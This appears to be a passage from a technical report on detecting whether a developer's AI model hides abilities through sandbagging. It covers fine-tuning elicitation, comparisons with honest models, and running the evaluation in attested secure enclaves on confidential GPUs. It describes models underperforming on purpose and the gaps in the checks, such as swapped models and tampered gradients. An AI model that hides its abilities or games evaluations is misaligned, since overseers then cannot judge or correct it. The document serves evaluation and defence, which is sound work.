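Here ℓᵢ is the model's error on the i-th training answer just before it first trains on that answer, and L_test is its average error on new questions after training. A model that guesses among four options has an error of 2 bits per answer. Suppose training on 100 questions reduces this to 0.5 bits. If the model already had the ability, its error might fall to 0.5 bits after only five questions, and the EDL would be 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 bits. If it had to learn the subject and its error fell steadily over all 100 questions, the EDL would be about 75 bits. The software in an enclave could calculate this from the training log without showing the log to anyone. The result would need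 careful interpretation, because a model that is only learning the answer format also improves quickly at the start.

A model that already has an ability and is not sandbagging may still do badly because it misunderstands the instructions or refuses to answer, and fine-tuning can raise its score by fixing either problem. Refusal is a particular problem in tests of cyberattack skills. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's plan to fine-tune its open model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous tasks, it asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after training and to separate refusals from real failures.

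How much a false alarm matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the question is how dangerous the model could become after a little training, an ability that sixteen demonstrations can teach is worth reporting whether or not the model was hiding it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers train on the test task to remove any sandbagging, since this is easier than detecting it. But before telling a rival or a regulator that the rival's model hides its abilities, an evaluator needs stronger evidence than a higher score after fine-tuning.

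### Comparing the suspect with an honest model

The evaluator can get such evidence by training a comparable honest model on the same demonstrations. If both models improve by the same amount, the training probably taught the skill or corrected an ordinary weakness. If the suspect model improves much more, it probably had a hidden ability.

In the table above, Cedar gained 17 points on science questions and the unmodified Llama-3.3-70B it came from gained 5, so Cedar's extra gain was 12 points. The password alone raised Cedar's score by 8 points, from 37% to 45%. The extra gain is therefore much closer than the raw gain to the amount Cedar was hiding.

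To see how certain such a result is, suppose both models answer the same 200 new questions before and after training. The totals below match the real percentages, but the sample size and the counts of changed answers are invented.

| Model | Right before | Right after | Newly right | Newly wrong | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 74 | 108 | 46 | 12 | 17 points |
| Honest | 100 | 110 | 24 | 14 | 5 points |

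For a model with gain g (as a fraction) on n questions, of which u became right and v became wrong, the variance of the change per question is

s² = (u + v)/n − g²

This is 0.261 for the suspect and 0.188 for the honest model. If the changes in the two models are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in gains is

0.12 ± 1.96 × √((0.261 + 0.188)/200) = 0.12 ± 0.093

or roughly 3 to 21 points. The suspect probably did improve more than the honest model, but the extra gain could be small. With only 50 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −7 to 31 points, and the evaluator could not rule out that both models had improved equally.

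Fifty tasks would still be enough to confirm a very large gain. In the running example, the rival's model went from solving 4 cyberattack tasks to solving 35. If an honest model went from 4 to 10, with eight tasks newly solved and two newly failed, the rival's gain would be larger by 50 percentage points, with an interval of about 32 to 68.

These intervals cover only chance variation in which questions the evaluator asked. They leave out differences between training runs, which can be large. In the experiment on Qwen3-32B, about one run in five failed. The evaluator should therefore train each model several times and choose the best version of each on a separate set of questions. It also helps if the two models start with similar scores, since a model that starts low has more room to improve.

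Even comparing a model with its unmodified original can overstate how much ability was hidden. Oak gained 36 points on the hacking exercises, 30 more than the unmodified Llama-3.3-70B. But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, to 41%, well below the original model's score. The red team's training had apparently damaged Oak's hacking skills as well as hiding them, and the demonstration also repaired the damage.

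A rival may have no honest model to offer. The researchers had one for Cedar because they had made Cedar from a public model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* notes that auditors usually receive a single set of weights. The developer may have saved earlier versions, but none is likely to be both about as capable as the final model and known to be honest. If the sandbagging arose during the main training, every version with the ability may also hide it. Le and colleagues, whose steering method also depends on an honest reference model, list finding one outside the laboratory as an open problem.

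The developer also has an interest in which comparison model is used. A company that had hidden an ability could offer a comparison model that learns unusually fast from demonstrations, which would make the suspect's gain look normal. An outside model avoids this problem but may be a poor match. For example, the blue team's trusted model won or drew 97% of its tic-tac-toe games, which made Maple, a larger model that was not hiding its ability, look suspicious because it won or drew only 5%.

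The best substitute is probably a group of models, such as the suspect's predecessor, an early version of the suspect and a public model of similar general ability. If the suspect gains far more from fine-tuning than any of them, the fine-tuning is less likely to have taught it the ability. The evaluator could also use the suspect as its own control by training it on something it cannot already know, such as programs in an invented language. If sixteen demonstrations hardly improve its programming in that language, but sixteen cyberattack demonstrations add 60 points to its cyberattack score, it is unlikely to have learned the attacks from the demonstrations.

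### What the session has to allow

Some of these needs have already come up between an evaluator and a developer. METR's review of the gpt-oss-120b experiments, which it carried out under a nondisclosure agreement, produced 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One was to train on material closer to ProtocolQA, a biology test on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI responded by adding laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to the training data. METR could only advise on training that OpenAI carried out itself, whereas an evaluator in an enclave session would choose the training. The two sides would have to agree in advance to allow:

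- Demonstrations of the tested task itself, including dangerous ones, and as many as the type of question requires.
- Several runs with different settings, such as the learning rate, the number of passes and the strength of the drift penalty. The evaluator should be able to adjust these after a failed run without negotiating a new session.
- Reinforcement learning with the evaluator's own scoring program, both from the original model and from one that has already trained on some demonstrations.
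- At least one comparison model that goes through the same training. If it is also secret, the developer has to load a second set of weights into the enclave.
- Enough test items that play no part in the training or in the choice of the best version. In the example above, 200 questions left a margin of about 9 points either way, and halving it would take 800. The evaluator with 50 cyberattack tasks would have only 34 left for testing if it used 16 as demonstrations, and fewer still if it set some aside to choose between versions.

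## Setting up a session that both sides can check

To meet these requirements, the developer would have to run a lot of unfamiliar code next to its weights, and the evaluator would have to load its demonstrations into a machine full of the developer's code. Each side therefore has to check the software before sending anything secret.

The closest public precedent is a pilot that tested a model without training it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) reports that outsiders evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, in an enclave that kept the weights hidden from the evaluators and the evaluators' prompts hidden from Google.

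In the first of two evaluations, AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered hazards including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In the second, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts. Both evaluations used PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets organisations submit, approve and run code on each other's private data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and the hardware, a single Nvidia H100 with an Intel processor on Google Cloud. A training session could follow much the same steps.

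### Before anyone sends a secret

The two sides first agree on the code and the release rule. The evaluator cannot see the real model, so it can write its code using a mock version that takes the same inputs and returns the same kind of output. In the running example, the developer might supply a tiny model that writes nonsense, and the evaluator might supply a file of harmless exercises in the same format as its cyberattack demonstrations. Either side could add a line of code that copies the other's secrets into the results. To prevent this, each side reads the other's code, and PySyft runs only what both have approved.

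One of the two sides, or a third party, then starts the enclave and pays for it. This host could load altered software, or leave a remote login open and change the program later. The agreed operating system therefore has remote login, keyboard and screen disabled, and the attestation check would expose a different system. The host's only remaining privilege is turning the enclave off. A developer acting as host could end a session it regretted, but not secretly, and the two sides could agree beforehand to report every session that ended early.

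Everything else depends on the attestation check. The chip's maker builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The maker also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the next before handing over control. In the usual scheme, the measurement after layer i is

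mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(layerᵢ))

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Changing one byte in any layer changes every measurement from there on. The evaluator then receives a signed report with three main parts:

report = Sign(m, n, pk)

Here m is the final measurement, n is a nonce (a random number the evaluator has just chosen), and pk is the public half of a key pair that the enclave generated when it started. The GPU produces its own report, which the evaluator also needs to check.

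A dishonest host could replay a report from an earlier, honest enclave, but that report would contain the wrong nonce. The host could also pass on a genuine report and then divert the evaluator's connection to another machine, but that machine would lack the private key that matches pk, so it could not read what the evaluator sent. If the host runs old chip firmware with known vulnerabilities, the evaluator can see the version and refuse it, because the chip ties its firmware version to the signing key.

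A matching hash helps only if the evaluator knows what software it stands for. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore call for reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file. The evaluator can rebuild the software itself or leave this to others, since a single honest person who publishes a different hash will expose a substitution. The developer makes the same checks with its own nonce, so neither side relies on the other's verdict.

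### From the keys to the shutdown

Neither side releases its keys until these checks are done. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), an earlier design from the University of Cambridge, describes the exchange in detail. The developer encrypts its weights with a new key, then encrypts that key so that only the enclave can recover it. The evaluator does the same with its data. A host who copies the files in transit cannot read them. If the host restarts the enclave, the new enclave has a different key pair, and both sides must repeat their checks.

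Once the weights and data are inside the enclave, the agreed software hashes them before it runs anything. The developer then cannot swap the model between the first score and the last, and the evaluator cannot claim afterwards that it used other tasks. Showing that the developer loaded the right model to begin with takes separate evidence.

The main risk during the run comes from code that one side has hidden from the other. When the run ends, the software releases the agreed scores. Either party could still misquote the result, or hold many sessions and mention only the one it liked. In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave signs a statement that ties the result R to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the data:

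(h_model, h_code, h_data) → R

It publishes this statement in a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry without being detected. If an evaluator held ten sessions and reported only the largest gain, the log would still contain entries for the other nine.

Finally, the software shuts the enclave down. The chip creates a key to encrypt the enclave's memory when the enclave starts and destroys that key when it stops. The keys for any data on disk exist only in that memory, so no one can recover an adapter that is still inside when the session ends, even if the host has copied the disk.

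### Code that one side keeps hidden

Reading each other's code works badly when the code is a trade secret. A developer's inference code, which turns a prompt into an answer, reveals the model's architecture. The evaluator's scoring program may reveal what the evaluator is looking for.

Trask, Messing and colleagues solve this with a list of allowed operations. Even a secret program consists of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, that are not secret and cannot send data anywhere. A developer can hide part of its code, and the tool syft-restrict certifies that the hidden part calls only operations on the agreed list. The evaluator might see that a hidden function uses matrix multiplication and addition, but not in what order. If the function also called an operation that opens a network connection, it would fail the check.

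An allow-list restricts where data can go, but it does not ensure that the hidden code works properly. A hidden function could multiply every answer by zero using only permitted operations. It could also hide secrets in an output that the release rule allows, so that rule needs its own limits.

In the pilot, Google did not use the allow-list for the whole model because running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. Some proprietary code remained that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against a list. AVERI knew this and accepted that it had to trust that code. Google's model server exchanged data with the other software through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. It therefore needed no network connection for this exchange, which lowers the risk of a leak.

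### What else the evaluators had to trust

The paper describes two other gaps. Google publishes the expected hashes of its enclave operating system, the source code is open, and outsiders have validated the build process. But nobody outside Google can reproduce an individual build, because each one uses private signing keys. AVERI could confirm that the enclave ran the system Google had announced, but could not rebuild that system to check it against the public code.

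The second gap seems more serious. Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude. But in the pilot, Google could have signed a false report without Intel's help, and AVERI would probably have had no way to tell. There is no sign that this happened. Between actual rivals, it would be better to use a cloud company that belongs to neither side and have the evaluator itself check the chip maker's signature.

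ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, urges providers to let customers attest all the software an enclave's security depends on. The pilot fell somewhat short of that standard, although it protected real secrets on both sides, which no earlier trial had done. ANSSI also considers confidential computing alone insufficient to secure a whole system.

Its release rule also let the evaluator see more than a pair of scores. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses, but AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and graded them by hand. A developer might let an evaluator read a model's answers to a limited set of prompts, but still refuse if the evaluator has retrained the model.

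### The two earlier trials

OpenMined had rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the test. GPT-2, a small open model from OpenAI, stood in for a secret Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and services from Microsoft and Nvidia verified it. The company that supplied the model therefore did not vouch for the enclave, which was an advantage over the Gemini pilot.

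Both sides read and signed all the code, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of machine time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a less precise figure of under two hours for the evaluation. It concludes that a government body and an AI company can jointly govern a test in this way, with each able to veto any computation.

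*Attestable Audits* instead has the auditor show its code and data to a regulator but not to the developer. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox, a closed-off area where faulty or malicious code cannot interfere with the rest of the software. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The prototype had no GPU, so they had to compress the model and could generate only about two words a second.

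| | GPT-2 trial (2024) | *Attestable Audits* (2025) | Gemini pilot (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets at stake | None, public stand-ins | None, public model and benchmarks | Proprietary weights, private prompts |
| Test material | 5 biology questions | 3 benchmarks, 500 prompts each | AILuminate reserve prompts; Singapore's prompts |
| Hardware | One H100, Microsoft cloud | Processors only, Amazon cloud | One H100, Google cloud |
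| Control of code | Both sides read everything | Regulator reads the audit code; sandbox | Both sides approve; some of Google's code stays hidden |
| Record of the result | Log shared by the two parties | Public log | Result goes to the evaluator |

Schnabl and colleagues come closest to training a model. In their preparation step, the enclave compresses a model and signs a statement linking the original's hash to the compressed version's hash. They mention that the same step could include fine-tuning. An evaluator could then prove that an adapted model came from a particular original without showing either model to anyone.

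### When the job is training

Software for training in enclaves is less mature than software for inference. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that confidential computing for AI has focused on inference and lists frameworks for confidential fine-tuning among the projects still to be done.

The developer would first have to supply code that computes gradients, which show how the error changes with each trainable number. Software for serving a model to customers normally leaves this out. For a layer with a LoRA adapter, the output is y = (W + BA)x, where x is the layer's input. If g is the gradient of the error L with respect to y, the training program needs

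∂L/∂B = g(Ax)ᵀ

∂L/∂A = Bᵀg xᵀ

∂L/∂x = (W + BA)ᵀg

The first two lines show how to adjust the adapter. The third, which passes the error back to the previous layer, contains W, the developer's secret. So the evaluator cannot bring its own complete training program. The developer's code must run the forward and backward passes, and the evaluator supplies the demonstrations, the loss function and the settings.

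The developer's hidden code could offer a few commands, such as "answer this prompt" and "return the gradients for this example". A program that both sides have read would call these commands and update the adapter. The allow-list could cover gradient calculations too, as they consist of the same kinds of arithmetic. But a model too large for one GPU needs code that sends data between chips, so a simple ban on communication would no longer work. Training programs also save their progress to disk by default, so the two sides would have to remove that function or make it write only encrypted files.

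Training also gives the developer a new way to cheat. The developer's hidden code could shrink the gradients whenever the examples look like cyberattacks. The score would then hardly rise, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden skill. Because the code would use only permitted operations, the allow-list would not catch it.

The evaluator can test for this by moving one adapter number θ slightly up and down and checking that the error changes as the gradient predicts:

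[L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)] / 2ε ≈ ∂L/∂θ

The errors also come from the developer's code, so this is not proof, but the code would have to fake both consistently. The evaluator could also hide a harmless made-up fact among the cyberattack demonstrations and check whether the model learns it. An existing method, vTune, plants patterns in training data for a similar purpose. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that vTune catches only providers who skip the training altogether.

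A system called AFTUNE checks the calculations. A client chooses the data and settings for fine-tuning a proprietary model, and the provider trains it on ordinary machines. The training is divided into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few training steps. During training, the provider sends the client hashes of the intermediate states at the edges of each block. The client later picks blocks at random, and an enclave recalculates them. If the provider tampered with 5% of the blocks, checking 60 would expose it about 95% of the time. AFTUNE does not hide the client's data from the provider, so it would not meet the evaluator's needs on its own. But a session could use the same kind of spot check, with reference code already read by an auditor whom both sides trust.

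Attestation is poorly suited to sessions where the settings change after a failed run. It covers the software an enclave loads at the start, while people who fine-tune models watch the error, adjust the learning rate and sometimes rewrite code along the way (Bing, Zhang and Zhang, 2026, *INTCC*). INTCC divides the enclave in two. The person doing the training gives commands in one part, and a fixed, attested program in the other runs them on the private data. This program tracks where information from the data goes and blocks any release that the agreed policy does not allow. It also produces a mathematical proof that the session obeyed the policy, without revealing the commands.

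INTCC suits an evaluator who wants to experiment with a developer's weights without disclosing its methods. Bing and colleagues designed it for one party that owns the data and another that writes the code, but in an elicitation session each side would bring both data and code. For most sessions, it would be simpler for the two sides to approve ranges in advance, such as learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001 and up to 1,000 passes, and treat the evaluator's choices within them as private data. Without agreed ranges, twenty changes would take about nine hours of meetings if each needed as much discussion as the GPT-2 trial did.

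Reinforcement learning requires the scoring program to run inside the enclave as well. AVERI's staff could grade Gemini's responses afterwards, but training needs a score for each of perhaps thousands of attempts before it can continue. For cyberattacks, the scorer might start a practice target, run the model's attack on it and check whether the attack worked. A list of arithmetic operations is far too narrow for that, so a sandbox like the one in *Attestable Audits* would work better. The sandbox would also have to contain the attacks, since the model might write an exploit that damages the scorer. If the scorer uses a second AI model as a judge, that model has to be in the enclave too.

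### Designs that open the model without training it

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a "glass-box" design to give evaluators deeper access to models inside enclaves. Evaluators would use a standard interface to measure the model's internal workings without seeing the raw weights, and a controlled exit would limit what they take away. The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, each of which spreads trust differently among the parties. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but nobody has yet built and tested the interface.

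Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, describes a similar architecture in a white paper. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, summarise it for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave platform Pour Demain used. The evaluator could do four things:

- Record the model's activations, which are its internal states.
- Steer the model by changing those states.
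- See which of its specialised sub-networks handle each word.
- Compute input gradients, which show how the output depends on each part of the prompt.

None of these changes the weights or trains an adapter. Computing input gradients comes close to training, because it passes the error back through every layer, as in the third equation above. A developer that had built that function would have done much of the programming for LoRA training, but would still need to add the adapter, its two gradients and the update step.

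Pour Demain also ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight confidential GPUs with a tool attached for reading the model's internal states. The Gemini pilot used only one GPU, so this is useful evidence that enclave evaluations can handle bigger models, although Tinfoil has a commercial interest in saying so.

The glass-box paper lists suppressed capabilities among the things its design should help evaluators find. An evaluator who could not train the model would have to rely on reading and steering its internal states. In the experiments described earlier, steering failed to bring out hidden abilities unless the researchers knew how the model behaved when honest. An interface that allows training would therefore be considerably more useful against sandbagging.

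### Is it the deployed model?

A developer could follow the whole procedure and still load the wrong model. It might load a copy with the cyberattack skill removed and sell customers the original. Every signature would be valid, but the training would not reveal the skill.

A published hash of the base model offers some protection, because an enclave can hash whatever the developer loads and compare the two. Jin and colleagues' system assumes that the provider has published such a hash. TikTok's open-source evaluation tool ManaTEE puts the model's hash in the nonce field of the attestation report. A session that did this would need to hash that hash together with the evaluator's random number, or the host could replay an old report.

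The hash shows that the developer loaded the file it had committed to, but not that its customers are using that file. To prove that they are, the public service also has to run in an enclave. In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave that serves users looks up the audited model's hash in the public log and won't start if the developer loads anything else. Part of such a system is already in commercial use. Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, runtime and system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

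Any change to the weights also produces a completely different hash, even if the developer only compresses them for cheaper serving or makes a small update a week later. For compression, a signed statement linking the two versions would solve the problem. After an update, the evaluator would have to decide whether its result still applies.

If the public service does not run in an enclave, the evaluator can send the same prompts to it and to the model in the session, with random sampling turned off, and check that the answers match. Small numerical differences between machines can change occasional words, so it helps to compare the probabilities of possible next words, if the service shows them. For a fair comparison, the session must also reproduce any system prompt or answer filtering that the public service uses.

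If two models answer 1% of ordinary prompts differently, the chance that 300 random prompts show no difference is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). A perfect match on 300 prompts is therefore fairly good evidence that the models differ on less than 1% of such prompts. But cyberattack requests may make up much less than 1% of ordinary use, so a developer who had removed only the model's skill at cyberattacks would probably pass. The evaluator cannot simply compare answers to its secret tasks, because sending those tasks to the public service would reveal them to the developer.

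A developer that recognised the test could also answer it with a different model from the one its customers get. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making such tests less conspicuous by having an auditor use an employee's account to send prompts that look like ordinary internal use and check whether the responses change over time. This might reveal that the developer had replaced a model after the session, but only if the developer cannot tell which account the auditor is using.

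A published hash combined with an attested public service is much stronger evidence than matching outputs, but it requires the developer to change how it serves its customers. Publishing the hash alone takes little effort, and it would also help with the comparison model, the suspect's predecessor. If the developer had published that model's hash on the day of its release, the evaluator could be sure that nobody had altered it for the session.

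## Running the training job on confidential GPUs

Once both sides accept the software and the model, the training still has to fit in the enclave's memory and finish in a reasonable time. Confidential mode hardly slows a GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) multiplied large matrices on Nvidia's B300 GPU at 99.8% of the normal speed. Confidential mode mainly slows data transfer, because the hardware encrypts most of what travels between chips. The slowdown therefore depends on which links a training step uses and how much data it sends over them.

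### One training step, link by link

Suppose the evaluator trains a LoRA adapter for the rival's model on one machine with eight GPUs, using eight demonstrations per step. The demonstrations start in the enclave's encrypted processor memory and travel to the GPUs over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. The GPUs cannot read the enclave's memory directly, so the driver encrypts the demonstrations and copies them to a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. The GPUs then fetch and decrypt them. The processor's commands to the GPUs also cross PCIe in encrypted form.

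Each GPU keeps its share of the weights, the adapter and the intermediate results in its own memory, which is in the same package as the chip. According to Yin and Wang, the hardware blocks outside access to this memory but does not encrypt it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write at one point in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that data stays encrypted there too, but their list of what the hardware encrypts omits GPU memory, so Yin and Wang are probably right.

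A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so each of the eight might hold a slice of every weight matrix (tensor parallelism). At each layer the GPUs have to add up their partial results before continuing. This exchange, called an all-reduce, goes over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) does not encrypt NVLink in its multi-GPU confidential mode. That mode gives one customer the whole group of GPUs and treats the links between them as private. The later Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) encrypts NVLink, so several customers can share a machine's NVLink switches. The host still runs the program that configures those switches, and Yin and Wang point out that customers cannot yet attest that program.

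| Link or memory | What a training step puts there | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor memory | Demonstrations, training program | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe | Demonstrations, commands, weights when loading | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer in the 2026 tests |
| GPU memory | Weights, adapter, intermediate results | Access blocked, not encrypted | Access blocked, not encrypted |
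| NVLink | Partial results, gradients | Not encrypted, reserved for one customer | Encrypted |
| Network between machines | Whatever the machines have to share | Encrypted, by way of both processors | Encrypted, by way of both processors |

The GPUs exchange far more data with each other than the demonstrations contain. If each of the eight demonstrations has 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each token takes four bytes, 64 kilobytes cross PCIe. If the model represents each token with 8,192 two-byte numbers, a single all-reduce covers 262 megabytes. Tensor parallelism typically uses four all-reduces per layer, so a model with 80 layers needs about 84 gigabytes of exchanges per step, over a million times the size of the demonstrations.

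Blackwell GPUs may still need a bounce buffer for PCIe transfers. Yin and Wang found bounce buffers in use on their Blackwell machines, as did Asad and Grunseid, although Nvidia has promoted Blackwell as the first GPU capable of TEE-I/O, in which the GPU joins the enclave directly and no longer needs the buffer. Asad and Grunseid explain that the direct path depends on a standard called TDISP, and that their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support. Anyone planning a session now should probably assume the slower, buffered path.

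In confidential mode, the link to a B300 GPU carries about 11 gigabytes per second, against 55 in normal mode. Yin and Wang measured almost the same speeds on an H200, so the newer GPU has not made this link faster. They reached 34 gigabytes per second by running several separate processes, whereas Asad and Grunseid found that using more threads in one program did not speed up transfers. Both results can be right, because each process gets its own secure channel to the GPU, while threads in one program share one.

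### What eight GPUs lose

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, trained models on eight B200 GPUs with confidential mode off and on, using two number formats, bf16 (16 bits per number) and FP8 (8 bits). One model was a mixture of experts, which passes each token through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks.

| Model | Normal time | Confidential time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
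| 41 billion parameters, bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the whole loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs, since arithmetic and memory access ran at their usual speed. In a separate test on four GPUs, all-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. The paper calls this a loss of about 10%, but its own numbers give 16%. If slower exchanges are the only cost, the slowdown s of a training run is roughly

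s = f × (b_off / b_on − 1)

where f is the share of normal running time that the GPUs spend waiting for exchanges, and b_off and b_on are the exchange speeds with confidential mode off and on. With these speeds, a 13% slowdown would mean that the GPUs were waiting about 70% of the time. That seems high, so other delays may have contributed. Short messages between GPUs, for example, took about four times as long as usual. A run that waited only 20% of the time would lose a little under 4%, so 13% is not a fixed price for confidential training.

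The FP8 result is harder to explain. Asad and Grunseid reason that 8-bit arithmetic shortens each step while the exchanges stay the same size, so encryption takes up a larger share of the step's time. But in their test, FP8 steps took longer than bf16 steps even in normal mode, at 14.5 seconds against 13.95. On this evidence bf16 is the better choice, because it was faster in both modes.

Workshop Labs, a company that fine-tunes open models on its customers' private data, reports a similar slowdown for its own system, Silo. Confidential mode added 11 minutes to a two-hour run, or about 9%. According to Tinfoil (2026), whose platform Workshop Labs uses, customers send encrypted data into the enclave, training runs there on several GPUs, and the resulting weights never leave. The base models are public, so no developer has secret weights to protect. Silo therefore shows only that commercial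 fine-tuning in an enclave works when one party, the customer, has secrets.

Both figures come from firms with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Independent researchers have published much worse results, though for older or simulated hardware. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines data parallelism, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model, trains on different examples and shares its gradients with the others. Nvidia had not yet released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own GPU encryption software. With four GPUs, a training step took 8.7 times as long on average, and about 42 times as long in the worst cases.

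Most of this came from the number of separate messages. In the usual form of all-reduce, the GPUs pass pieces of the gradients around a ring, and each one has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. With n GPUs and k all-reduces per step, each GPU performs

N = 4k(n − 1)

encryption and authentication operations. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, needed 142 all-reduces per step, which makes 1,704 operations on four GPUs. When Lee and colleagues grouped the gradients into larger messages, the slowdown for this model fell from about 42 times to 3. Dividing the model's weights between two GPUs, instead of copying them to both, cost only 21%.

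These results probably overstate the slowdown on Blackwell, where Nvidia's own encryption reduces NVLink's speed by only 10 to 20%. Lee and colleagues also trained GPT-2 XL on one example per GPU at a time, so each GPU did little computation per exchange. A LoRA run with data parallelism would exchange much less data, since the GPUs share only the adapter's gradients. For the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix in the earlier example, they would exchange 1/256 as much.

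Older GPUs also had too little memory. In *PipeLLM*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes. They chose batches large enough that some of the model's weights had to be kept in CPU memory and sent over PCIe whenever the GPU needed them. Confidential mode reduced training speed by 36.2% for a 30-billion-parameter model and by 14.0% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Their program, PipeLLM, predicts which weights the GPU will need next and encrypts them in advance, which kept the slowdown below 19.6%. An evaluator today could avoid most of this slowdown by using enough GPU memory to hold the whole model.

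### Memory for a 744-billion-parameter model

GLM-5.1, which Pour Demain ran in an enclave, gives some idea of how much memory a frontier model needs. Its weights take up 372 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, 744 at 8 bits and 1,488 at 16 bits. Asad and Grunseid found 183 gigabytes usable on each B200, so a machine with eight has 1,464, which is enough for the 8-bit weights but slightly too little for the 16-bit weights. Confidential mode reserves a fixed 0.7 gigabytes per GPU, which makes little difference.

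A LoRA session also has to store the adapter and the data for training it. The usual training method keeps about 16 bytes for each trained parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter in bf16
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages, which the training program uses to set the size of each change

An adapter with one parameter for every 256 in the model would have 2.9 billion parameters and take up about 46 gigabytes. The adapter and the model's 4-bit weights together would take up about 420 gigabytes, leaving over 1,000 gigabytes for intermediate results. A model made of smaller matrices would need a proportionally larger adapter, but there is plenty of room for one.

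Full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 11.9 terabytes for 744 billion parameters. Eight machines with eight B200s each have 11.7 terabytes in total, so the job would need a ninth machine even before storing any intermediate results.

Compressing the weights to 4 bits can change a model's abilities slightly. The evaluator should therefore measure the baseline score on the same compressed copy that it will train. Otherwise, damage from the compression could hide part of the gain from training.

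### Why several machines are harder than one

In ordinary data centres, GPUs in different machines exchange data through RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead go from the GPU to its machine's CPU, across the network to the other machine's CPU, and then to the other GPU. It crosses the slow PCIe path twice, and the CPUs encrypt and decrypt it along the way. Lee and colleagues expect CPU encryption to become the main bottleneck once training uses more than one machine.

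The slowdown from moving data between machines depends on how they divide the work. If nine machines each store a ninth of GLM-5.1's weights but every machine has to compute all the layers, each must fetch the other eight-ninths, about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. If each of a machine's eight GPUs receives 10 gigabytes per second, the transfer would take nearly 17 seconds, and it would have to happen at least once per training step.

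Giving each machine its own group of layers, called pipeline parallelism, would be far better. The machines would then pass on only intermediate results, such as the 262 megabytes in the earlier example, which would take about 0.03 seconds to send at 10 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode adds almost no overhead to pipeline parallelism on a single machine, but they did not test it across machines.

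The software may not reach these speeds. When Yin and Wang turned NVLink off on their B300 machine, Nvidia's communication library fell back to an ordinary network protocol and transferred only about 10 megabytes per second. At that rate, the same 262 megabytes would take 26 seconds. The evaluator and the developer would also have to attest every machine and make sure the enclaves exchanged keys only with each other.

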